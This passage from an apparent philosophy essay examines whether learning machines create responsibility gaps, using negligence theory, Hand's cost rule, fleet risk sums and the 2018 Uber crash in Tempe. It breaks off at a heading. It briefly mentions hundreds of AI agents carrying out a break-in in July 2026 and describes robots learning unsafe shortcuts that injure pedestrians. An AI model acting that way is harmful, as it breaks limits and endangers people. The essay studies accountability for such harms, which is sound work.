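2. She is to blame for it only if it resulted from something she did or failed to do earlier, such as not watching the videos.
3. She is to blame for not watching them only if she knew at the time that this was wrong, or is to blame for not knowing.
4. So she is to blame for the collision only if, at some point, she knowingly did wrong.

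People rarely do wrong while consciously believing that it is wrong, so most negligent people would turn out to be blameless.

Capacitarian philosophers reject this argument. They hold that people can be to blame for what they were unaware of if they should and could have been aware of it. In an example from George Sher, a mother leaves the family dog in a hot car while she collects her children from school. An unexpected dispute keeps her for hours, she forgets the dog, and it collapses from the heat. She never decided to take a risk, yet she seems to be to blame. Critics reply that people don't directly control what comes to mind. In *A capacitarian account of culpable ignorance*, Rudy answers that this objection relies on too narrow an idea of control.

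Alexander Guerrero has a more modest reply, which fits learning machines well. He thinks that someone who is unsure whether an act is permissible can be to blame for doing it anyway. Managers who know that their robots change their own routes may have no idea what the robots will do next, but they are aware of their ignorance. If they run no checks, they are ignoring a doubt they have, which is worse than overlooking a danger that never occurred to them.

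Königs's own answer works whoever is right about this. If negligence never deserves blame, then a mechanic who forgets to tighten the wheel of an ordinary lorry is blameless too. In that case the machine's autonomy is not why nobody is to blame, so there is no responsibility gap. Learning machines probably make innocent oversights more common, because it is hard to know what to check, but the excuse would still come from people's ignorance.

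### Foreseeing this harm and foreseeing harm of this kind

No manager could have predicted that the robot would hit this woman outside those vans on that evening. Whether this is an excuse depends on how specific foresight has to be. Timpe (2011), in *Tracing and the Epistemic Condition on Moral Responsibility*, discusses a challenge from the philosopher Manuel Vargas. Vargas works with the condition that a person is responsible for an outcome only if they could reasonably have foreseen it at some suitable earlier time. In one of his cases, 15-year-old Jeff decides to make himself rude and inconsiderate because he thinks it will attract girls. The plan works, and he stays that way. As a middle-aged manager, he lays off some employees in a degrading way without giving it a thought. He seems responsible for this, but at 15 he could not have foreseen those layoffs.

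In *The Truth about Tracing*, Fischer and Tognazzini (2009) reply that Jeff could have foreseen that he would treat some people badly, and that he didn't need to foresee anything more specific to be responsible. Likewise, a drunk driver is responsible even though he didn't know whom he would hit.

The robot's collision can also be described more or less specifically:

- This robot hits this woman beside these vans on this evening.
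- A robot learns to save time by driving on the road, and hits a pedestrian.
- A robot that learns to save time finds a shortcut that puts someone in danger.

Nobody could have foreseen the exact time and place. An engineer might have thought of the road if she had studied the driveways along the route. But anyone who designs a machine to save time should expect it to find dangerous shortcuts. Matthias's galloping robotic pet was dangerous for the same reason.

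Any harm is foreseeable if it is described broadly enough, though, since anyone can foresee that something may go wrong. *More Trouble with Tracing* accepts that Fischer and Tognazzini's strategy may succeed against Vargas's own cases, but doubts that it solves the general problem. Lawyers have argued about a similar difficulty for over a century. Witt and Savige (2023), in *Foreseeability Conventions*, report the complaint that judges can call virtually any consequence foreseeable or unforeseeable, depending on how they describe the events.

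In one of the classic cases Owen (2009) recalls, railway employees clumsily helped a man onto a moving train and dislodged his package. It contained fireworks, which exploded and toppled some scales onto a passenger at the far end of the platform. A New York court denied her compensation in 1928 because the employees had no reason to think the package endangered someone standing so far away.

One way to choose the right description is to ask what made the conduct careless. Zipursky (2009) develops a rationale for this "scope-of-the-risk" standard, under which careless people are responsible only for harms that fall within the risks they should have guarded against. If the chain was careless because it set no boundary to keep its robots off the road, a collision on the road is the kind of harm a boundary would have prevented. If its only lapse was to store batteries unsafely, the risk was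 fire, and that lapse does not make the chain responsible for the woman's ankle injury. People can still disagree about what made the conduct careless, but they cannot pick whichever description suits them.

### Counting the cost of a fleet

Harm of a given kind is easier to foresee when there are many trips. Suppose the chain's fleet makes 10,000 trips a year, and each trip has a 0.0003 risk of a collision, independently of the others. The expected number of collisions is

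10,000 × 0.0003 = 3,

and the probability of at least one is

1 − 0.9997¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.95.

The managers can therefore be 99.97% sure that any particular trip will go well, and 95% sure that there will be a collision within the year. They decided to run a fleet for a year, and they can predict fairly well what that will lead to, even though Matthias is right that a good average does not guarantee what one machine will do on one afternoon. So they need a good enough reason for running the risk. Being able to predict a collision doesn't make them reckless, since a large bus company can also be nearly sure that its buses will injure someone.

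If each collision does 15,000 euros' worth of harm, the expected loss is 45,000 euros a year. The American judge Learned Hand gave a well-known rule for comparing such a loss with the cost of preventing it. In the case that Hand (1947), in *United States v. Carroll Towing Co*, had to decide, a barge broke loose in New York harbour, hit a tanker's propeller and sank with its cargo of flour. The attendant had been away for 21 hours. If he had been on board, he could have called for help, and nearby tugs could have kept the barge afloat. Hand held that the owner should have had someone on board during working hours, and reduced the damages it could recover. He reasoned that an owner's duty depends on the probability P of an accident, the size L of the resulting loss and the burden B of precautions, and that failing to take a precaution is negligent if

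B < P × L.

The expected loss from a year of deliveries is 45,000 euros. If a fix that would prevent every collision costs 20,000 euros a year, the chain is negligent if it doesn't adopt it. If the same fix costs 60,000 euros, the chain may decline it without being negligent. The result is the same per trip, where the expected harm is 4.50 euros and the fix costs 2 euros in the first case and 6 in the second. Managers who worked this out and still refused the cheaper fix would be reckless, because they would be knowingly running an unjustified risk.

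The chain could still be negligent even if it was right to reject the 60,000-euro fix, because there may be cheaper partial measures. If driving more slowly beside parked vehicles cost 10,000 euros a year and prevented one collision in three, it would prevent 15,000 euros' worth of harm, and Hand's rule would require it. Hand also noted that the danger varies with time and place, and is greater when, for example, a storm threatens or the harbour is crowded. Managers should therefore compare costs and risks separately for busy and quiet streets.

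Managers of learning machines rarely have a figure as firm as 0.0003. Suppose they think the risk per trip is equally likely to be 0.0001 or 0.0009. Their average estimate is then 0.0005, the expected loss is 75,000 euros, and even the fix at 60,000 euros is worth buying. Now suppose a test could show which figure is right. If the risk was 0.0001, they could skip the fix and accept an expected loss of 15,000 euros. If it was 0.0009, they would pay the 60,000. The average is 37,500 euros, which is 22,500 less than buying the fix without testing, so the test is worth up to 22,500 euros in the first year. If managers refuse to pay 5,000 euros for it, their uncertainty does not excuse them. They are negligent by Hand's reasoning, even if the risk later turns out to have been low.

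Whether trips are independent affects how managers should react to an accident more than it affects the expected loss. If the robots share what they learn, one dangerous shortcut can spread through the whole fleet. The average could still be 3 collisions a year, but they would tend to come in clusters, and after one collision the managers would have reason to stop every robot. These calculations are the same whether the failures come from fixed flaws, as in robot A, or from real chance, as in robot B.

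### Why cost is not the whole test of care

Many moral philosophers accept that cost matters but deny that it is always careful enough to skip a precaution that costs more than the expected harm. Hand's rule adds up losses and savings without considering who bears them. If the chain declines the 60,000-euro fix, the net gain under this rule is 15,000 euros, but about three people a year get hurt so that other people can have cheaper deliveries. The figure for harm can also be unfair. If it consists mainly of lost wages, a pensioner's broken ankle counts for less than a banker's.

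James Lenman's example shows why the distribution of risk matters. Simpson and Müller use his policies E and F and add two of their own, G and H. Each policy affects 20 million people who would otherwise all face the same risk of death.

| Policy | Risk of death | Expected deaths |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No intervention | 1 in 500,000 for everyone | 40 |
| E | 1 in 1 million for everyone | 20 |
| F | 1 in 19 million for 19 million people, 1 in 100,000 for the other million | 11 |
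| G | None for 10 million people, 1 in 1 million for the other 10 million | 10 |
| H | 1 in 2 million for everyone | 10 |

Policy F leads to fewer deaths than E, but it makes a million people five times less safe than they were so that others can be safer. Lenman's "Precaution Thesis" rules F out. It requires people who impose a risk to take all reasonable precautions for the safety of each person affected, in a way they could justify to that person. Policy G meets this requirement if H is not available, because it makes everyone safer, though some more than others.

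The thesis can't require people to remove every risk, or nobody could drive a car. So costs still count, but the chain can't justify endangering the people on one street just by saying that the town as a whole is better off.

### How reliable a machine has to be

Simpson and Müller call the degree of reliability that a system ought to have its tolerance level. It depends on the cost of building the system, its value, the expected harm from its failures and who would suffer that harm. For a bridge, the level specifies things like the loads and earthquakes it must withstand. If the bridge falls because the engineer used too much sand in the concrete, she is to blame, and probably the official who inspected it is too. If it falls because someone drove a 7-ton truck across it despite a 5-ton limit, the driver is to blame. But if it falls after the kind of rain that comes once in 300 years, perhaps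 nobody is to blame, because making it strong enough would have used money better spent elsewhere.

With some products, one failure doesn't show whether the product was reliable enough. Simpson and Müller imagine a standard under which no more than 1 in 1,000 patients may hallucinate after taking a malaria drug. One patient's hallucination doesn't show whether the drug meets that standard until someone counts how many others hallucinated. Similarly, if regulators allowed a robot fleet 3 collisions per 10,000 trips, the woman's injury alone would not show that the fleet was too dangerous. A fleet that exactly met this standard would have an 8% chance of 6 or more collisions in a year, but only about a 0.1% chance of 10 or more, so 10 collisions would be strong evidence that a fleet did not meet the standard. Good overall figures would not excuse a manager who knew that this particular robot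 was driving on the road.

Simpson and Müller set two conditions for autonomous weapons. Civilians' risk of unjust death must be lower than it would be with an all-human force, and as low as is technologically feasible. They compare such weapons to a dam that protects a valley from floods. The dam could collapse, which is a new danger for the villagers, but they are still better off if the dam makes them less likely to drown overall.

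Both conditions are harder to apply to delivery robots. If the robots replace vans that used to hit more people, everyone on the street may be safer. If they put pedestrians at risk on pavements where vans never drove, the chain's choice is closer to policy F. The demand for the lowest feasible risk would also require the chain to make the 60,000-euro fix regardless of cost, which is stricter than the standard Simpson and Müller apply to bridges. That seems too strict if an extra 6 euros per trip would end the service and bring back more dangerous vans. But if the chain could easily afford the fix, it would be a poor answer to tell the woman that it costs more than her injuries, because she never agreed to the risk and may never have ordered groceries.

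### Deployment as a moral gambit

Mariarosaria Taddeo and Alexander Blanchard doubt that careful risk assessment is enough to settle who is responsible for an autonomous weapon. They think it would be unfair to hold people responsible for behaviour they neither intended nor could foresee, unless those people had accepted responsibility in advance. Someone who designs, develops or uses such a weapon while knowing that it may behave unpredictably can make what they call a "moral gambit", in which she hopes nothing will go wrong but accepts responsibility if it does. She has to make the gambit voluntarily, with a proper understanding of the weapon and a real choice about whether to use it. It does not come with a job, unlike the blank check that Champagne and Tonkens would have office holders sign.

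Taddeo and Blanchard allow the gambit only for weapons used without the aim of killing or permanently injuring anyone. With lethal weapons, they argue, the person deploying the weapon would be gambling with other people's lives. Civilians are immune from attack, and on this view even soldiers who give up their right not to be killed do so on the understanding that a machine's unintended behaviour will not kill them.

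Making the gambit, like signing the blank check, doesn't change how careful someone was, so it can't settle whether she deserves blame. The proposal is more useful as a condition on deployment, because a commander who has to understand the risks before she accepts them can't claim afterwards that nobody told her about them.

The ban on lethal gambits is harder to defend. Taddeo and Blanchard classify weapons by their purpose and grant that a non-lethal one may still kill, so its user also gambles with lives, though with a lower risk of killing. Simpson and Müller would permit a lethal weapon if it met their two conditions. Anyone who disagrees has to explain why civilians should face a higher risk of death from human soldiers than they would from machines. Simpson and Müller consider the reply that being killed by a machine is especially horrible. They expect this aversion to fade as robots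 become familiar. That is a guess, but even if the aversion lasts, it would have to be very strong to justify more deaths.

### Evidence of care

An assessor should look mainly for records made before the accident, because afterwards it is easy to think that everyone should have foreseen it. For the delivery robot, she should find out the following.

- Which tests the manufacturer ran, and on what. Tests of newly built robots are weak evidence about one that has been learning for weeks. She should check whether anyone tested robots that had already learned new routes, or looked for dangerous ways of saving time.
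- Which warnings people received, and who read them. These include complaints from residents, near misses and reports from other towns. A manager who read a warning and carried on may have been reckless, while one who never opened it was more likely negligent.
- Which limits the chain and the manufacturer set. Miller (2025) argues that the acceptable degree of unpredictability in a weapon depends on things like its firepower, its range, how close civilians are and whether it can go on learning during a mission. For the robot, the equivalent limits would be a low top speed, a boundary at the kerb and a rule that engineers check new routes before the robot uses them.
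- How staff monitored the robots after launch. The detour went on regularly before the collision, so the route records probably showed it. The assessor should find out whether anyone looked at them, how often, and whether that person had the authority to stop the robot.
- Which alternatives were available, and what people knew about their cost at the time. The chain could have used couriers, kept the robots to quieter streets or switched off the learning. If a manager considered one of these and turned it down, the assessor should ask for her reasons and check whether they took account of the people on the pavement.

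## Harms that remain when everyone took due care

An assessor may go through all these records and find that everybody took proper care. Suppose a version of the delivery robot that never leaves the pavement learns to wait a few seconds outside a certain garden gate. This saves time overall, because it lets people out of a narrow stretch of pavement before the robot goes in. An engineer reviews the new behaviour and approves it, because the robot is slow and is waiting in a sensible place. Behind the gate is a dog whose owner is out at work. Whenever the robot stops, the dog jumps up at the gate, and after six weeks the latch gives way. The gate swings out across the pavement and breaks a man's wrist.

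The latch was sound when the owner last checked it. The manufacturer had hired outside specialists to look for dangers, and none of them thought of this one. The chain's staff reviewed the robots' routes every week, but kept no ordinary camera footage, to protect residents' privacy. When the assessor replays the robot's records, the robot waits at the gate every time, and its rule of saving time fully explains this. So its behaviour was already fixed, it decided nothing, and nobody was careless. If this is a responsibility gap, then ignorance alone can create one and the thesis is false, but the thesis stands if this is an ordinary accident.

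### The case for a gap

Blameless ignorance is ignorance that a person is not at fault for. In *Artificial agents*, Veluwenkamp and Hindriks (2024) count it as an excuse, along with coercion and dizziness. They distinguish excuses from justifications and exemptions. A justification shows that someone did nothing wrong, as when she breaks a promise to help a friend move because her mother needs urgent care. Exemptions cover those who lack the capacity for moral control, such as young children. Blameless ignorance excuses the engineer who approved the pause, whatever caused that ignorance. She would be just as innocent if a colleague's lie had kept her from knowing about the dog.

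According to the thesis, an excuse that comes from ignorance does not come from the machine's autonomy. The best argument for a responsibility gap is that the same excuse can come from both.

1. Nobody is to blame for the man's wrist, because nobody knew what the pause was doing to the latch and nobody should have known.
2. Nobody knew because the robot found the spot by itself and stood there with no person watching.
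3. Finding its own way of working, without supervision, is what makes the robot autonomous.
4. So the robot's autonomy is the reason why nobody is to blame.

This fits Königs's definition. He requires autonomy to be the reason nobody is responsible, and he does not exclude cases where autonomy has this effect by keeping people ignorant.

Comparing the machine with a human courier strengthens the argument. A courier who stopped at that gate every day would have seen the latch shaking, and he would have been partly to blame for the injury if he had carried on regardless. The chain replaced him with a machine that records only how long things take, so nobody has to answer for the injury. Learning machines will keep creating cases like this, because they keep developing habits that nobody has thought about.

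It is harder to say whether more harms of this kind would make things worse. The legal scholar Kevin Jon Heller has compared accidents involving military AI with mistaken killings by human soldiers. According to *Countering the Humans vs AWS Narrative and the Inevitable Accountability Gaps* (2025), he thinks the responsibility gaps created by autonomous weapons matter only if they are larger than those armies already have. The article replies that nobody should accept the existing gap as inevitable, and that the two can't be cleanly compared.

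An example supports the second reply. Suppose couriers injure 100 people a year, 60 of them through somebody's carelessness, and robots replacing them would injure 50, 5 of them through somebody's carelessness. Blameless injuries would rise from 40 to 45, and from 40% of the total to 90%. The responsibility gap would grow by either measure, but half as many people would be hurt. An increase in blameless harms is therefore weak evidence that a machine has made things worse.

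### The accident reply

Veluwenkamp and Hindriks deny that responsibility gaps exist. They define a gap as a case where blame is fitting for something an artificial agent did, but no human being can be blamed for it. Nobody can be blamed for the broken wrist, but blame is not fitting either, so they would class it as an accident. They think that in other cases philosophers have concluded too quickly that nobody can be blamed, overlooking indirect blame, such as the blame a drunk driver deserves for having started to drink. In the gate case, though, the assessor has already looked for earlier carelessness and found none.

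Huzeyfe Demirtas argued in 2025 that responsibility gaps exist but are neither new nor troubling. Champagne quotes his analogy of a soldier who shoots an arrow into a war zone, where someone dies. Demirtas holds that the soldier is not responsible for the death if she took all reasonable precautions. Champagne objects that the arrow can only malfunction, whereas an autonomous machine can surprise people while working properly. He prefers the analogy of the cartoon revolver in *Who Framed Roger Rabbit*, whose bullets are little cowboys who can choose where to fly. His objection is fair if the machine really decides. The robot at the gate surprised people while working properly, but it chose nothing, so it resembles the arrow in the respect that matters to Champagne.

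One can also test the reply by removing the robot's autonomy. Suppose the engineer had programmed a simple trolley to stop at the gate every day, after equally careful checks. The accident would be the same, and so would her excuse. The courier comparison has a similar weakness. A courier who noticed the latch would be to blame because he noticed it, while one who could see no more than the robot recorded would be as innocent as the engineer. The comparison does show that the robot replaced a person who might have noticed the danger. That is a reason to build robots that report barking dogs, and a manufacturer that hears about this accident and ignores it may be negligent if a similar one happens.

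Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021), in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, raise a more practical difficulty for the accident reply. They agree that some harms without blame are unavoidable and acceptable, but they doubt that we can identify those harms using Simpson and Müller's comparison with collapsing bridges. Engineers already have standards of reasonable care for bridges, while it is disputed whether anyone can set such standards for AI. The paper cites the legal scholar Ryan Calo, who pointed out that American law's usual assumptions about knowledge and foreseeability may not apply to machines with emergent behaviour. Until there are accepted standards, a manufacturer can call almost any surprise an accident, which is a good reason to distrust such claims in real cases. The injury at the gate is still not a responsibility gap, because everyone there met any reasonable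 standard.

### How much depends on the word "gap"

Both sides can agree on every fact about the gate, including that nobody is to blame, that ignorance is the excuse, and that the robot's autonomy is part of the reason people were ignorant. They disagree about what it means for nobody to be responsible *because of* the robot's autonomy. On a loose reading, it is enough that autonomy caused the ignorance, so the case is a gap and the thesis is false. On a strict reading, autonomy itself must excuse people, even if they had known what was going to happen. It would not have excused the engineer if she had known about the latch and let the robot keep stopping there, even though the robot chose the spot.

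On the strict reading, the thesis that ignorance alone never makes a gap is true largely because of how its defender uses the word "gap", and anyone who prefers the loose reading can reject it without making a factual mistake. There is still a reason to favour the strict reading. An unattended boiler also runs without people seeing what it does, and if it slowly corrodes a hidden pipe, nobody thinks the resulting flood needs a special theory of responsibility.

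Part of the disagreement is substantive. Kiener argues in *AI and Responsibility* (2024) that a responsibility gap involves both an absence of responsibility and a need for it. Nobody is responsible for the movements of the planets, but nobody calls that a gap because nobody expects a person to be. Even on the loose reading, the argument from the gate shows only that responsibility is absent, so anyone who thinks the man with the broken wrist has been deprived of something still has to say what it is.

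### What else can go missing

Santoni de Sio and Mecacci offer four candidates. They think philosophers have used one name for several problems, with different causes.

| Gap | What is missing | Example | What is enough to produce it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Culpability | Someone to blame | A crash that no individual could have predicted or prevented | Unpredictability, or a large number of contributors |
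| Moral accountability | People's ability to explain their reasons to one another | A doctor who cannot explain a diagnosis she made with an AI system | Opacity |
| Public accountability | Officials' ability to explain their decisions to the public | A government office that relies on a private company's software | Opacity, or a company's secrecy |
| Active responsibility | People's awareness of their duty to prevent harm, or their ability or will to fulfil it | A manager who sincerely believes that users' privacy is not her concern | The habits and pressures of a workplace |

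None of these gaps requires that the machine's behaviour was objectively uncertain or that the machine decided anything. Only the culpability gap is the kind of responsibility gap the thesis is about. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci argue that even the culpability gap predates learning machines, since bureaucracies and companies also produce harms for which no individual is to blame. This is known as the problem of many hands, and Königs excludes it from his definition.

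The two accountability gaps show most clearly how ignorance can cause a loss even when neither choice nor chance is involved. The engineer can tell the injured man why the robot was standing at the gate, because its rule is simple. If a large neural network had picked the spot, she might have been unable to explain it. He would have lost an explanation but not someone to blame, because nobody was to blame in either case. In public offices the loss can be more serious. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci cite research by Zouridis and colleagues, which found that digital systems had moved discretion from caseworkers, whom citizens could meet, to programmers and data analysts, whom they could not. They also mention cases collected by Virginia Eubanks in which private contractors could not or would not explain errors in the software that American states used to allocate welfare benefits. Such software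 can be entirely deterministic, so the loss does not depend on chance.

The active responsibility gap is different because it exists before anyone gets hurt. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci give the example of soldiers who know they must use a new weapon lawfully but lack the training to do so or the strength to resist pressure from their superiors. If harm follows, an assessor will often find that somebody was careless, perhaps the person who sent them out untrained.

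Santoni de Sio and Mecacci worry about a lack of culpability for three reasons: people who can easily escape blame may take less care, victims may be less likely to get compensation, and people may find it harder to make sense of their anger. The remedy for the first is a demanding standard of care. Blaming people who met that standard would give nobody a better reason to meet it. The remedy for the second is liability rules, which need not depend on blame, while the third worry is the hardest to answer.

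### From blame to control

Veluwenkamp and Hindriks think the real problem is instead a "control gap", a discrepancy between the causal control an agent exercises and the moral control it should have or imitate. Moral control is the ability to recognise moral reasons and act on them. The delivery robot has causal control over where it stops, and so over what happens around it, but a dog in distress or a child in its way gives it no reason to act unless an engineer has provided for that. This control gap exists as soon as the robot is in use, even if the robot never hurts anyone.

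They argue that people have a duty to close such gaps, at least until the remaining risk is morally acceptable, and they suggest four ways to do it:

- making the machine a moral agent;
- giving people meaningful control over it;
- engineering it to be safe;
- controlling it by social means.

The machine's mechanism may be fixed or random, since a robot that cannot respond to moral reasons is dangerous either way.

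This question is more useful to people about to deploy a machine than whether someone could later be blamed, but it adds little to the assessment of a harm that has already happened. If the chain left the risk higher than was acceptable, it failed in a duty and the assessor can blame it for that. If it reduced the risk enough, the broken wrist is an accident. Deciding which is true requires the same comparison of risks, costs and alternatives as deciding whether the chain was negligent.

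Veluwenkamp (2025), in *What responsibility gaps are and what they should be*, argues that the concept of a responsibility gap is defective and that two others should replace it: the misalignment of control and the "epistemic responsibility gap", which is the difficulty of finding out who is to blame. An assessor needs the second concept when she can't tell whether the engineer really looked at the new pause or just ticked a box. Somebody may well be to blame in that case, so she would be wrong to record an accident only because a log is missing.

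### Wanting someone to blame

The injured man may be angry even after he has heard the whole story. Danaher (2016), in *Robots, Law and the Retribution Gap*, argues that such anger could become a social problem. People want to see someone punished when they suffer harm, and as robots cause more of it, they will more often find no suitable target. He calls this a retribution gap and thinks it is much harder to close than gaps in legal liability. An insurer can pay compensation, but no one can deserve punishment on another's behalf. People may then look for scapegoats, or lose faith in courts that refuse to provide a culprit. There are already signs of misdirected anger. After a self-driving car killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018, people near Phoenix threw rocks at self-driving vans and slashed their tyres.

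This is compatible with the thesis, because a retribution gap depends on what people want, and people can want things they have no claim to. Danaher reports Daniel Tigard's view that if no machine or human is a fitting subject of blame, the demand for one is illegitimate and leaves no gap. Steven Kraaijeveld has tried to debunk the desire for retribution itself, arguing that retributive intuitions are a poor guide to who deserves blame. Neither reply removes the desire, so a town that uses robots still has a reason to investigate accidents openly. *Reactive Attitudes and AI-Agents* considers the problem from the victims' side and gives attitudes such as resentment an important role in how victims can make sense of what happened to them.

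Experiments suggest that many people are willing to blame the machine. In *Do People Hold a Humanoid Robot Morally Accountable for the Harm It Causes?* (2012), Peter Kahn and colleagues had 40 undergraduates each spend about 15 minutes with a humanoid robot, which then misjudged the student's score in a game and cost them a 20-dollar prize. In interviews afterwards, 65% of the students held the robot morally accountable to some degree, less than they would have held a human but more than a vending machine. The sample was small, the loss was minor, and a sociable robot with a face probably attracts more blame than a plain wheeled robot. But the students' reactions to a real loss are better evidence than their opinions about an imaginary one would be.

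How much such findings can show about who is responsible depends on what responsibility is. Oimann and Tollon, in *Responsibility Gaps and Technology* (2025), trace much of the dispute about gaps to two rival kinds of theory. On response-independent theories, whether someone is responsible depends on facts about her, such as her knowledge and control, and other people's reactions are at best evidence of those facts. On response-dependent theories, which go back to the philosopher Peter Strawson, attitudes such as resentment constitute responsibility. If nearly everyone started blaming toddlers, a response-independent theorist could say that people had misjudged what toddlers are capable of, while a response-dependent theorist would have to say that the blame was not fitting and explain what makes blame fitting.

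Oimann and Tollon think the experiments are most awkward for philosophers who hold a response-dependent theory and deny that there are gaps. If blaming practices determine who is responsible, and people blame robots, these philosophers should take seriously the possibility that robots are to blame. They can reply that blame must be fitting. The students may have thought Robovie had a mind, and if it had none, their resentment was no more fitting than fear of a stick that looks like a snake. On either theory, then, the 65% figure shows how a victim or a juror is likely to react, but a further argument is needed to show whether the reaction is justified.

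Oimann and Tollon's diagnosis explains only part of the disagreement. They find response-independent assumptions in Sparrow and Roff, who believe in gaps, and also in Danaher, Kraaijeveld and Himmelreich, whom they class as doubters. So authors who share a theory of responsibility still disagree about gaps. Oimann and Tollon found nobody who combines a belief in gaps with a response-dependent theory. In the case of the gate, followers of both theories could agree that nobody is responsible and still disagree about whether to call this a gap.

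### Whether some gaps are welcome

Danaher (2022) argues in *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps* that some responsibility gaps are worth having, though most writers assume they are bad. He starts from moral dilemmas. For example, a doctor can save only one of two patients, aged 80 and 50. Whichever she saves, she fails someone she had a duty to help, and Danaher thinks no calculation of benefits erases that failure. People can deal with such choices by persuading themselves that the choices are not tragic, delegating them to somebody else, or making them and living with the result. Delegation usually just moves the burden to another person. A machine could make the choice without suffering from it, but people are relieved of the burden only if they accept that nobody is responsible for what the machine chooses.

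Danaher claims only that this is sometimes true, and admits that some machines increase the burden. An automated triage system, for example, needs a rule for ranking patients, and the committee that writes that rule may face the doctor's dilemma on behalf of thousands of people. His argument also applies to few accidents. Nobody at the grocery chain had to choose between two duties when the robot stopped at the gate, so there was no relief to weigh against the broken wrist.

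Champagne argues, mainly against Königs, that the idea of a harmless responsibility gap makes no sense. Königs allows that gaps may arise but sees little reason to worry about them. Champagne replies that a responsibility gap is a problem by definition, just as a calamity must bother someone to be a calamity. He thinks that if Matthias had called it "the responsibility problem", nobody would have thought to accept that it exists but deny that it is a problem. He also argues that being able to assign responsibility is good because it deters people from causing harm, so being unable to assign it must be bad.

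That conclusion is too quick. When detectives can't find a man's murderer, something has gone wrong if he was stabbed, but not if he died of a heart attack. Champagne's inference is sound for cases like the stabbing, in which someone ought to answer for a wrong and nobody can be made to. If gaps are problems by definition, we have to show that a harm involves such a problem before we can call it a gap, so his definition doesn't support the view that the accident at the gate was one. He also thinks only autonomy in a strict, free-will-like sense produces gaps, so by his own account the accident could not have been one.

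Gogoshin (2024), in *A way forward for responsibility in the age of AI*, accepts that gaps arise where AI is used, but holds that they are neither unique to AI nor caused by it, and doubts that blame is worth much. According to the philosophers the article discusses, blame deters wrongdoing, brings wrongdoers to feel remorse, expresses protest at the disregard they showed, or serves as retribution. Each of these purposes presupposes a wrongdoer, or at least someone whose conduct ought to change. The engineer at the gate showed nobody any disregard, and she should do nothing differently in future except watch for dogs.

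### Answering for a harm without being at fault

Kiener gives the best account of what the injured man can still demand. He holds that a person is morally answerable for a harm if she caused or contributed to it and had a duty to guard against harm of that type. He calls this answerability strict because it doesn't require fault. His main example, from the philosopher Bernard Williams, is a lorry driver who runs over and kills a child through sheer bad luck. The driver had a duty to guard against hitting people and did everything that duty required, but it would be appalling if he told the parents that the death had nothing to do with him. He owes them an account of what happened and an acknowledgement of his part in it, even if he can only say that he did his best and failed.

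Kiener supports this with the legal philosopher John Gardner's idea that a reason does not disappear when someone fails to do what it was a reason for. A father who had reason to take his children to the beach today but can't should take them tomorrow, or at least apologise. In the same way, the driver's duty to protect pedestrians leaves him with a duty to do the next best thing when he fails to protect one. Kiener offers strict answerability as the best explanation of why the driver must not just walk away, but does not claim that this is a proof.

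With AI, many people meet the two conditions together. In one of Kiener's examples, Carol designs a self-driving car that speeds up when its sensors find a clear road, but it occasionally mistakes a break in the fog for a clear road. Dan, the owner, fits tyres that save fuel but grip badly in the wet. Neither choice alone would have caused a crash, but together they do. Kiener argues that both must answer for the whole crash, because one person's responsibility doesn't reduce another's. So must the testers, regulators and managers who contributed. In his view, the trouble with AI is therefore an abundance of responsibility, because nobody can call all these people to account and picking out a few would be arbitrary and unjust.

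Porter reached a similar view through delegation, but Kiener's condition is easier to apply because it does not require an assessor to decide whether the machine's purpose was good enough. However, the result can depend on how broadly the type of harm is described. The chain had a duty to guard against injuries to pedestrians, but hardly one to guard against swinging gates. On the broad description, the chain has to answer to the man with the broken wrist, which seems right, since its robot stood outside that gate every day for six weeks.

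Kiener recognises that strict answerability does not supply the blame that believers in responsibility gaps want. He replies that once people have a fair and workable way of making each other answer, it is unclear why they would also need blame, except where the answers reveal a fault. The lorry driver case supports his view. Philosophers have discussed that accident for decades as a case of bad luck, without concluding that the driver's innocence in the child's death left a gap in morality.

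Kiener's worry about abundance seems exaggerated. He allows that some people have a stronger obligation to answer than others, and that it may be right to approach them first. The injured man can therefore start with the grocery chain, which sent out the robot, knows its records and profits from it. If he asks something the chain can't explain, it can bring in the manufacturer. Kiener also suggests that someone can volunteer to answer, so that others can turn to that person without treating anyone unjustly. A grocery chain could do this before its first delivery by printing a name and telephone number on each robot.

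## Two incidents examined step by step

The delivery robot's accidents were invented, so their facts were complete. For real harms, an assessor depends on what people recorded and what companies release. Two cases with unusually full public records are the death of a pedestrian hit by a self-driving test car in Arizona in 2018 and a break-in by hundreds of AI agents in July 2026.

### The death of Elaine Herzberg

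On the evening of 18 March 2018, a Volvo driven by an experimental Uber system hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a wide road in Tempe, Arizona, away from any crosswalk. Rafaela Vasquez, employed by Uber as the car's operator, sat behind the wheel to watch the road and take over in an emergency. The US National Transportation Safety Board investigated the crash, and its report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), sets out what the system recorded. The agency looks for causes and does not assign blame, so its findings can inform a moral judgment but don't provide one.

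| Seconds before impact | What the system took Herzberg for | What it predicted or did |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 5.6 | A vehicle | Not in the car's path |
| 5.2 | An unknown object | Standing still |
| 4.2 | A vehicle | Standing still |
| 3.9 | A vehicle | Moving along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | A vehicle and an unknown object by turns | Standing still or moving along the next lane |
| 2.6 | A bicycle | Standing still |
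| 2.5 | A bicycle | Moving along the next lane |
| 1.5 | An unknown object | Partly in the car's lane, so the car planned to steer around it |
| 1.2 | A bicycle | Fully in the car's lane: the system recognised an emergency and held back the brakes |
| 0.2 | A bicycle | The system sounded an alarm and planned a gentle slowdown |

The car was travelling at about 44 mph for most of this time and hit her at 39 mph. Each time the label changed, the system discarded her earlier positions, so it could not detect that she was walking across the road. It never labelled her a pedestrian, and its designers had not accounted for people crossing outside a crosswalk.

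Uber had designed the system to suppress braking for one second after it detected an emergency, because false alarms might otherwise make the car brake violently. After that second, it would brake hard only if this could prevent the crash, not just to soften the impact. The Volvo also had its own automatic emergency braking, but this switched off whenever Uber's system was driving, because both companies expected the two sets of radar to interfere with each other. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's movements with its own system on and ideal sensors. The car missed her in 17 and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three.

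Vasquez's phone was streaming a television show throughout the trip. She spent 34% of the time the car was moving looking down towards where she had put the phone. She looked down again about 6 seconds before the impact and looked up about 1 second before it. According to the NTSB, an attentive operator would have had 2 to 4 seconds to react and prevent the crash.

### Who was at fault in Tempe

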